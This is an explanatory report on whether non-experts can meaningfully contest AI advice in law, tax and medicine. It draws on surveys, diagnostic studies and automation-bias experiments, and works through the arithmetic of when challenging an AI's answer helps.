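# Whether non-experts can meaningfully contest AI advice in law, tax and medicine

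## What it takes to contest an AI's advice

People without professional training now ask AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT medical, tax and legal questions. Insurers and public authorities also use AI when making decisions about these people. Some of the answers and decisions are wrong. Patients and taxpayers need to be able to notice these errors and act on them, and some lawmakers count on them to object. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

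A non-expert here is a person with no professional training in the field in question, so a tax lawyer is a non-expert on medical questions. To contest an answer or a decision is to challenge it on its merits, with some prospect of changing it or its effects. Arguing with a chatbot and then following its recommendation anyway does not count, and neither does complaining to an office that has no power to act on the complaint.

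### Advice and decisions

Sometimes a person is free to ignore an AI's advice, as when they ask a chatbot whether a chest pain needs a doctor or whether a home office is deductible. But if they follow the advice, they usually bear the consequences. An American who files a wrong tax return on a chatbot's advice still owes the tax, probably with interest and penalties. The financial adviser Patrick Runyen told Quartz (2026) that taxpayers can't use ChatGPT's advice as an alibi.

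In the other situation, an insurer, a court or an authority uses AI in a decision about the person. If the person ignores the decision, the treatment stays uncovered or the tax bill grows. To change it, they have to persuade somebody with the authority to do so, and they may not know that AI played a part. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to Congress's audit office, GAO (2026). Well over half were still in development. Some of the IRS's AI tools help to select tax returns for audit, according to GAO's public summary. About half of the 126 projects do not appear in the agency's public reporting, because the IRS considers them too sensitive or because they are research projects exempt from disclosure. A taxpayer who wants to know whether AI played a part in an audit therefore has only a partial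 list to consult.

The two situations can occur in the same case. ChatGPT users already ask it to decode medical bills, spot overcharges and help appeal insurers' refusals, according to OpenAI material in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). A person who appeals this way relies on one AI's advice to contest a decision that another AI may have helped make, and any mistake in the advice goes into the appeal.

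### How many people ask, and how good the answers are

Health is the best-documented use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. Fifteen percent used them to help decide whether to see a doctor, and a wrong answer there can mean that no professional ever looks at the problem. Use was more common among college graduates (44%) than among people with a high school education or less (23%), and more common among the rich than the poor, which suggests that the typical user has other places to turn for help.

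The health research organization KFF (2026) found that 29% of American adults used AI at least monthly for health information, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI told Axios in January 2026 that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT health questions every day.

AI use in tax is catching up. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026), a March poll of 1,200 people, found that 19% had used AI to help prepare their return. It also found that 11% had done so for the first time, though the wording leaves unclear whether that means 11% of the AI users or of the whole sample.

 

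Tax questions on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 were at four times the level of a year earlier, according to OpenAI data reported by Government Technology (2026). In a survey by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, 16.3% of people with a recent dispute had asked a chatbot about it (*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*).

Non-experts are consulting systems that, in some tests, now outperform professionals. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The study compared physicians with MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models, the software behind chatbots, to work through a medical case. The test resembles a consultation more than an exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases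 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The physician or the AI chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis.

MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of those cases. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The gap was smaller on a second set of more typical emergency cases, at 80% to 47%. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for the hardest cases. A simulation also cannot show whether patients would fare better. Still, a physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would have made its answers much worse, and a patient relying on instinct is unlikely to do better than the physician.

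Other studies give a less one-sided picture. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) summarizes a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, in which language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis needs that list, because it contains the alternatives.

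### Why advice is hard to judge, even afterwards

Professional advice is often what economists call a credence good, meaning that the buyer has to take its quality partly on trust, both before and after paying. With most purchases, the buyer eventually learns the quality through use, for example when a bad umbrella leaks.

Contesting an AI's advice is hard partly because people see only what happened, not what would have happened under different advice. If a chatbot attributes a cough to a virus and the cough clears up, the diagnosis may have been right, or the patient may have recovered from something else. A tenant who settles a dispute for $2,000 on a chatbot's recommendation never learns what a judge would have awarded. An improper tax deduction can go unnoticed until an audit, and a filer who misses a deduction may overpay for years without knowing it.

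Outcomes also depend partly on luck. A lawyer who correctly estimates an 80% chance of winning will still lose about one in five such cases, and a client who loses will be tempted to blame the lawyer. To tell bad advice from bad luck, the client would need the results of many similar cases or enough legal knowledge to assess the reasoning, and non-experts generally have neither.

Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Among people who used chatbots for health in the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. Those ratings may well be deserved, but most of the raters had no independent way to check the information. Similarly, 89% of tax filers in a Bipartisan Policy Center poll, whether or not they used AI, were at least somewhat confident that their return was correct. In a 2024 KFF poll, however, 56% of American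 adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them, and even half of those who used AI lacked that confidence.

### The steps of contesting

To contest an AI's advice, a person first has to ask the question in a way that brings out the relevant facts, and then recognize a good answer among plausible ones. If the answer is wrong but stated confidently, they have to resist accepting it. Experiments on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment) suggest this is difficult. They then need evidence to support their doubts, which they can get by checking the answer against sources and figures, asking another chatbot or a professional for a second opinion, or having an AI argue the opposite case.

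If an institution has already made a decision, the person has to contest it in a forum with its own rules and deadlines. They can appeal to an insurer, argue before a court or tax authority, or invoke any legal right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. If the decision has already caused harm, the last step is to recover the losses. Few disputes need every step, but failing at an early one can keep the person from reaching the later ones. For example, a patient who never suspects that a refusal was mistaken will not appeal it.

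### When a challenge improves the answer

A person contesting an AI's advice has to challenge wrong answers and accept right ones. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the person challenges, and the false-challenge rate is the share of right AI answers that they challenge. Neither rate means much without the other, because someone who disputes every answer has a perfect detection rate but does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

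Take a yes-no question that the AI answers correctly with probability p, and suppose that a challenger who rejects its answer adopts the opposite one. Each wrong answer challenged becomes right, and each right answer challenged becomes wrong. Write d for the detection rate and f for the false-challenge rate. The challenger then gains (1 − p) × d in accuracy and loses p × f. The gain exceeds the loss only if

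d / f > p / (1 − p).

When a challenger's own verdict replaces the AI's, the challenge is meaningful only if the rate at which the challenger corrects the AI when it is wrong, divided by the rate at which they overrule it when it is right, exceeds the odds that the AI is correct.

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a person challenges 30% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. The person has some skill, since they are twice as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one. But their challenges correct 30 errors and overturn 135 right answers, so the number of right answers falls from 900 to 795. At 90% accuracy, challenges help only if the person is more than nine times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one. This person's challenges would help only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time.

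Suppose the person instead sends the challenged answers to a competent checker rather than replacing them. The checker examines 165 answers, corrects the 30 errors and leaves the other 135 alone, so the number right rises to 930. Checking 165 answers at random would have found only 16 or 17 errors. A person's suspicion can therefore be quite useful as a reason to ask someone else, even if overruling the AI on that suspicion alone does damage.

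The following table keeps the person's two rates fixed and varies the accuracy of the AI.

| AI's accuracy | Ratio needed for replacement to help | Right answers per 1,000 after replacement | Checks per error caught, if referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.5 | 630 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 4 | 740 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 795 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 99 | about 845 | 50.5 |

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a non-expert to justify replacing its answers without help. At 99% accuracy, even a person who caught every error would do net harm if they also replaced more than about 1% of the right answers. Real questions often have more than two possible answers, so a patient may rightly reject one diagnosis and settle on another that is also wrong. If only half of the replacements for wrong answers are right, the person must catch twice as many errors for each right answer they replace to avoid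 net harm.

Whether to refer an answer to a professional depends on the price of the check and the harm an error would do. If a professional charges $100 to look at an answer, the person in the example spends $550 for each error caught at 90% accuracy and $5,050 at 99%. That is too much to spend on correcting a small tax deduction, but it may be well worth spending to catch a missed cancer. A cheaper check lowers these amounts, provided the checker is still competent. The physicians' scores in the Microsoft study show that a professional title does not guarantee competence on the hardest cases.

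The arithmetic has two limitations. It counts all mistakes equally, but an untreated heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary trip to the emergency room, so a person may sensibly accept many false alarms to avoid it. It also uses an average, while people contest particular answers. Someone who notices that a chatbot has assumed the wrong marital status or overlooked a drug allergy has good reason to think that this answer is much less reliable than the system's answers usually are. Non-experts often know the facts of their own lives better than the system does, so a challenge based on those facts can easily pass the test.

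When someone appeals an institution's decision, a reviewer checks it, much as in a referral. The person appealing does not pay the full cost of the check and could gain money or treatment, so they have a reason to appeal even if the decision was right. Reviewers should therefore expect many unfounded appeals as well as sound ones. A sound appeal succeeds only if the reviewer looks at the case afresh and has the authority to change the outcome.

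## Asking the question and recognising a good answer

Asking a chatbot a good question and recognizing a good answer are both hard. In a trial led by the University of Oxford, chatbots named the right medical condition almost every time when researchers typed in the facts, but they were little help to ordinary people who typed their own messages.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (LLMs are large language models), Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine that the problems had come up at home. Doctors helped write the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother feels constantly out of breath and exhausted.

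The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. Most of the control group typed the symptoms into a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Participants then said what condition might explain the symptoms and what they would do, such as call an ambulance, see a family doctor or stay at home.

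When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Chatbot users did no better than the control group on either measure.

The 60-point drop in naming the condition got most of the attention, but the scores on what to do may matter more, because a patient who mistakes gallstones for an ulcer and still goes to the hospital will probably get the right diagnosis there. On what to do, people using the models scored only about 12 points below the models alone, largely because the models themselves did worse on that question. Someone who gave the model every fact and followed its advice exactly would still have made the wrong choice in more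 than four cases out of ten.

One of the researchers wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that chatbot users were less likely than the others to identify the condition. In its summary, the team goes further and concludes that people "are better off not using chatbots". That is too strong for the part of the study about deciding what to do, where chatbot users did no better than the control group but did not do worse either.

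### Where the answer was lost

About half of the mistakes appeared to happen because participants typed too little information or left out the most relevant symptoms, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant wrote of severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The scenario also described the pain's location, severity and frequency, which would probably have led the model to suggest gallstones. But someone who has never heard of gallstones has no particular reason to think the location of a stomach ache matters.

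Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the same case of a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote about a terrible headache and a neck too stiff to look down, and got advice from GPT-4o to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine or tension headache. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and got advice to go to the emergency room because it could be meningitis or a brain hemorrhage.

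Blaming the user alone for the bad answer would be unfair. The user left out the sudden onset but did mention the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began. The user also could not have known that one more word would have produced the opposite advice. Bean and colleagues saw similar swings in the advice when a participant mentioned that somebody had just returned from Saudi Arabia.

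Participants could describe the symptoms well and still make a poor decision. The chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations in the same reply, and participants struggled to tell them apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). If a reply suggests both indigestion and gallstones, and one is right, a researcher scoring the model could give it credit, but the patient still has to choose between them, which takes some of the medical knowledge they came for.

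The participants were not ill, and real patients could do better or worse than they did. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up case. Somebody in pain has a stronger motive to be thorough. But the participants left out important facts even with a written list in front of them, and real patients don't have such a list.

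### Letting the chatbot ask

Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, thinks that users should not have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. Doctors learn a lot by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one.

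Google researchers tested this idea in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) by having 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app describe their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. The basic version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two others worked through the questions medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse. The remaining two chose their own questions but had to continue the conversation for several turns before giving a final list of possible conditions.

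All four versions that asked questions were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. Accuracy means that the list of up to five conditions included the diagnosis the user later reported getting from a health professional. The versions that asked standard medical questions reached 77.5% and those that asked their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So whether the chatbot asks questions seems to matter more than which ones it asks.

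Breda and colleagues also gave the transcripts to clinicians, who produced less accurate lists from the same conversations. This suggests that the model could make good use of an ordinary person's account once it had drawn it out. The clinicians were at a disadvantage, though, because they could not examine the patient or ask further questions.

The study scored the AI's list rather than the user's conclusion, so it does not show whether users ended up better informed. It covers the part of the Oxford problem that comes from missing information, but not the difficulty of choosing. A patient shown five possible conditions, one of them correct, is in much the same position as the Oxford participants who got good and bad suggestions together.

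A model's questions also help less when patients are vague. *MedRoundsQA*, a test from September 2026, uses simulated patients whose clinical facts stay the same while their way of talking changes. In one example, a patient who mentions the telling details first gets well-aimed questions and a correct diagnosis of heart failure, while a patient who describes the same illness vaguely gets generic questions and a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. On 60 difficult cases, resident physicians questioning the same simulated patients were right 48% of the time, nearly double the models' score. These results are better evidence of how a conversation can go wrong than of how often it does, because Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients failed to predict the trouble real people had.

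### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now several generations old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current models were significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the model in the trial. Those are the company's own figures, but the Google results suggest that the change is an improvement.

Tests without human users give less encouraging results for advice on where to seek care. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, although those that reason at length before answering had improved at identifying cases where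 self-care was enough.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 960 replies to variations on 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but those are probably the emergencies a non-expert is most likely to recognize without help.

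The same test varied what the patient's family and friends thought. When they played the symptoms down, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases rose nearly twelvefold, and most changes were toward less urgent care. That estimate is imprecise; the plausible range is about four to 37. Still, a user who mentions that their husband thinks it's nothing may change the answer without meaning to.

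No published trial seems to have given members of the public a 2026 model and measured what they conclude. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, comes close to repeating the Oxford trial with a larger sample. It enrolled 6,360 people to compare an AI chatbot with an ordinary internet search and finished in July 2025, but no results appear to be out. The effect of better models is hard to estimate precisely, but its direction is fairly clear. Better models can correct their own misreadings and ask for missing information, but choosing among their suggestions depends partly on the person.

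### What people ask about the law

The best record of real legal questions comes from the survey that JUSTICE ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 3,287 people surveyed, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those had used a chatbot for help with it. Seventy-seven shared their conversations, but they chose which ones to share, so the collection may leave out the most embarrassing or private.

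Many of the questions were about everyday problems such as faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions, dismissals and debt collection. People asked what their rights were and what to expect in court, often in simple terms. One person pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Another used the chatbot to check on a solicitor who had verified a building's height with Google Maps.

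Many people asked for a letter, or a better version of one they had already written, rather than asking a legal question. One person wanted a script to read over the phone after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a home they had left months earlier. Someone who asks a chatbot to make a complaint "more impactful" has usually already decided that the complaint is sound. The chatbot returns a polished letter, which can look as good when the claim is hopeless as when it is strong. Others wanted reassurance, including a person who asked the leading question of whether the chatbot agreed that they had a medical negligence case.

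Only 6% of the chatbot users had no other source of help. On average, chatbot users used 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes, but they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). JUSTICE did not assess whether the chatbots' replies were correct or find out what people did with them.

In law, as in medicine, the person asking may not know which facts matter. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-4o and from British lawyers to 18 questions inspired by posts on an online legal advice forum. In one, a landlord had told a tenant that a dog was fine but was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. GPT-4o replied that the verbal consent could count if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer added that the lease might contain a term allowing changes only in writing, and that the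 UK Supreme Court had upheld such terms. The tenant had not mentioned such a term, and GPT-4o did not tell them to check for one.

Another question misnamed the law. It described a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", issued to a father whose vehicle got stuck on a speed bump. GPT-4o accepted the name and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket was probably under section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns orders that apply to a particular road. A defense based on GPT-4o's reply could have addressed the wrong offense.

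A third person asked about a council that had refused permission for a metal fence and objected to its color. GPT-4o recommended complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits generally needs no planning permission, and that the rules do not restrict color or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The non-expert had asked about the refusal when the better question was whether they needed permission at all. Schneiders and colleagues did not grade any of the advice, so these comparisons assume the lawyers were right.

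### Judging the answer

A non-expert who has asked a good question still has to judge the answer. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), later published in NEJM AI, tested whether non-experts could do this. The study took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy, placing 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

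The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 participants each, using 30 answers from doctors and 30 from each AI group. In one experiment, participants rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
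| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They rated the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors', and the small differences in the AI's favor could be due to chance. So people trusted inaccurate AI answers roughly as much as answers from a doctor on a website. This is worrying, though it falls a little short of the overtrust in the paper's title.

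The rate at which participants rejected answers as invalid gives a rough idea of the detection rate, although rejecting an answer is not quite the same as challenging it. Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, so they were about 2.6 times as likely to reject a poor answer as a good one. If these were yes-no questions and participants replaced every answer they rejected with the opposite, they would somewhat improve the answers of an AI that was right 56% of the time, but worsen those of any AI that was right more than about 72% of the time. In both cases, they would still accept 87% of the poor answers.

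Some of the low-accuracy answers may also have been less poor than that label implies. An answer could be put in this group because most of the physicians marked it "maybe", so not all of them were plainly wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers much lower than doctors' answers, while those who did not know it saw no significant difference. Some of the AI answers may have been put in the low-accuracy group partly because of that prejudice, in which case the participants' judgment was better than it looks.

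According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Zada and colleagues compared experts and non-experts directly by having both assess 94 answers that ChatGPT-4.0 gave to incomplete questions about symptoms. Both groups judged 31% of the answers correct, and they agreed with each other only 34% of the time. A non-expert's approval was therefore a poor guide to an expert's, though we cannot tell from these figures which group approved more answers.

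### Recognizing the author and recognizing an error

Schneiders and colleagues used their 18 legal questions in three experiments with 288 people in all. In the first, 100 participants read advice from GPT-4o and from lawyers and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it. Those who did not know the source rated the AI's advice higher, at 7.23 to 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants found a similar preference, 7.08 to 6.82. When the researchers labeled the advice with its source, both ratings rose, but the lawyers' rose more, which nearly closed the gap (7.42 to 7.30). The gaps are small, and people's readiness to act on a single paragraph of legal advice from either source is perhaps more striking.

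In the third experiment, 110 participants rated how likely it was that each piece of advice came from a lawyer. They scored 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one text from a lawyer and one from GPT-4o, a typical participant would have a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's text as more likely to come from a lawyer. Participants in the medical study identified the source 50% to 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

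The 0.59 measures how well people could tell who wrote the advice, not how well they could spot bad advice. A person could learn to identify AI writing perfectly from its style and still be unable to say which of its claims are false. A tenant who knows that their lease has no pets clause can spot an error about it, whoever wrote the advice. Knowing the author helps a person find errors only if one author makes more of them than the other, and nobody checked that for these 18 questions.

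People who open ChatGPT already know that an AI is answering. They need to judge whether a particular answer is wrong, and experiments that plant errors in AI advice test that ability more directly.

### The cues people use

People who lack the knowledge to check an answer tend to judge it by how it reads. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score several language models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks got denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted wrong answers as credible if they were well formed. They also mixed up criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness and relevance.

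**Length** was little help in telling accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones in the medical study. The accurate answers averaged 44 words and the inaccurate ones 40, a difference well within chance. People don't always prefer longer answers either. Participants preferred GPT-4o's legal advice to the lawyers', although it averaged 124 words and theirs averaged 170.

The effect of complexity is less clear. GPT-4o's legal advice scored as considerably harder to read than the lawyers', and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken difficulty for quality, though they did not test this. In the medical study, however, participants said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors', which is not surprising because some of the doctors' HealthTap answers read like hurried notes, with typing errors and abbreviations. But participants felt they understood inaccurate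 AI answers (4.48 out of 5) about as well as accurate ones (4.58), so this feeling did not help them tell the two apart.

A formal legal answer can mislead because a reference to a statute looks like evidence of research. In the speed bump case, GPT-4o took its reference from the question, so the person asking would have seen their own mistake repeated in more official language.

Tone is not a safe guide to whether advice is good. Many people probably take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and some will have learned to distrust it and prefer an answer that hedges. In the two headache conversations, GPT-4o gave the dangerous advice in cautious terms, suggesting what the user "might be experiencing", and gave the correct advice as a firm instruction. When a HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained why, while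 GPT-3 said that it was possible but not guaranteed. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a hedged answer can be wrong or dangerous.

People's confidence in their judgment was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When participants in the medical study guessed the source of an answer, they rated their confidence at around 3.9 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect guesses.

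Some evidence supports judging a chatbot's answer by whether it asked questions first. In the Google study, the versions that did so were more accurate, and a user needs no medical training to notice the difference. The study compared ways of setting up a chatbot, so it does not prove that a particular answer is right just because the chatbot asked questions first. But a user who gets a diagnosis after describing a stomach ache in a single sentence can reasonably ask the chatbot what else it needs to know.

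## Holding out against a confident wrong answer

When an AI gives a wrong answer, people often accept it, even on problems they could have solved alone. Physicians do this too. The remedy that has worked best is telling people after each answer whether they were right, but people rarely get that feedback on legal, tax or medical advice.

### How automation bias works

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether their landlord can keep the deposit to pay for ordinary repainting, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. Because the tenant now has an answer, they may never check the lease or the rules on deposits. If they do check the lease, they read it with the chatbot's answer in mind, and a vague clause about leaving the place in good condition looks like confirmation. Psychologists call this pull toward a first answer anchoring. The tenant may also feel more certain than before, even though they have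 learned nothing except the chatbot's answer.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 Americans to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, showed them an AI's estimate, and asked again. When the two estimates differed, people moved at least slightly toward the AI's number about 80% of the time. The researchers had deliberately made much of the advice poor, and people's average error was about the same before seeing it (45.7%) as after (47.0%).

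AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions about small details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 3%. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. A wrong answer about a film is harmless, but recognizing that they don't know is also what leads people to consult a doctor or a lawyer.

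The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research, and researchers later found the same tendency among clinicians using computerized decision aids, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* The bias can lead to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong recommendation, or errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A tax filer who misses a deduction because the chatbot never mentioned it has made an error of omission.

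The review's clearest experimental example is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise gave only partial protection.

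### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how the public reasons with an unreliable chatbot. They recorded their hypotheses in advance (preregistration), then ran three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant faced seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

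Participants with access to the chatbot, GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with one solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when they were wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the problems, so its effect when they did was probably larger than these averages suggest. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. People who happened to face more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

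When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all the experiments. The pooled figure is lower partly because the third experiment rewarded some participants for accuracy. Some published accounts, including The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, give the first figure as 80%, while others give the pooled figure as 73%. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong advice and solved the problem 19.7% of the time. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected it but gave another wrong answer.

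Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates how often that happened. The wrong advice was always the tempting answer, and people without a chatbot got more than half the problems wrong, so many who followed the AI might have given the same answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

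The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. With the chatbot available, the time limit cut accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%, about the same drop as on a problem without the chatbot. Under time pressure, frequent users solved 71% of the problems when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong.

It is less clear whether the time limit made people more likely to follow wrong advice. In this experiment's results, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, but the paper's pooled analysis implies about 80% with the limit. People under the limit also rejected right advice (33%) slightly more often than wrong advice (28%), so their rejections no longer helped to tell right advice from wrong. Some may simply have run out of time.

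In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and they rejected less of the right advice too (7.8% compared with 12.4%). But they still followed most of the wrong advice, and solved 45.5% of the problems on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

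Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. People who trust chatbots a lot are therefore likely to consult them more and catch fewer of their errors.

### Physicians with AI training

Professional knowledge and training in AI do not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

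The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional medical resources. Half could see the original suggestions, while the other half could see versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The adjusted gap was larger for the participants' first-choice diagnoses, at 18 points.

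Those averages include the three cases with unaltered suggestions. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss was about 28 points per affected case. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether using ChatGPT with planted errors was worse than not using it. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, even though a large effect remained.

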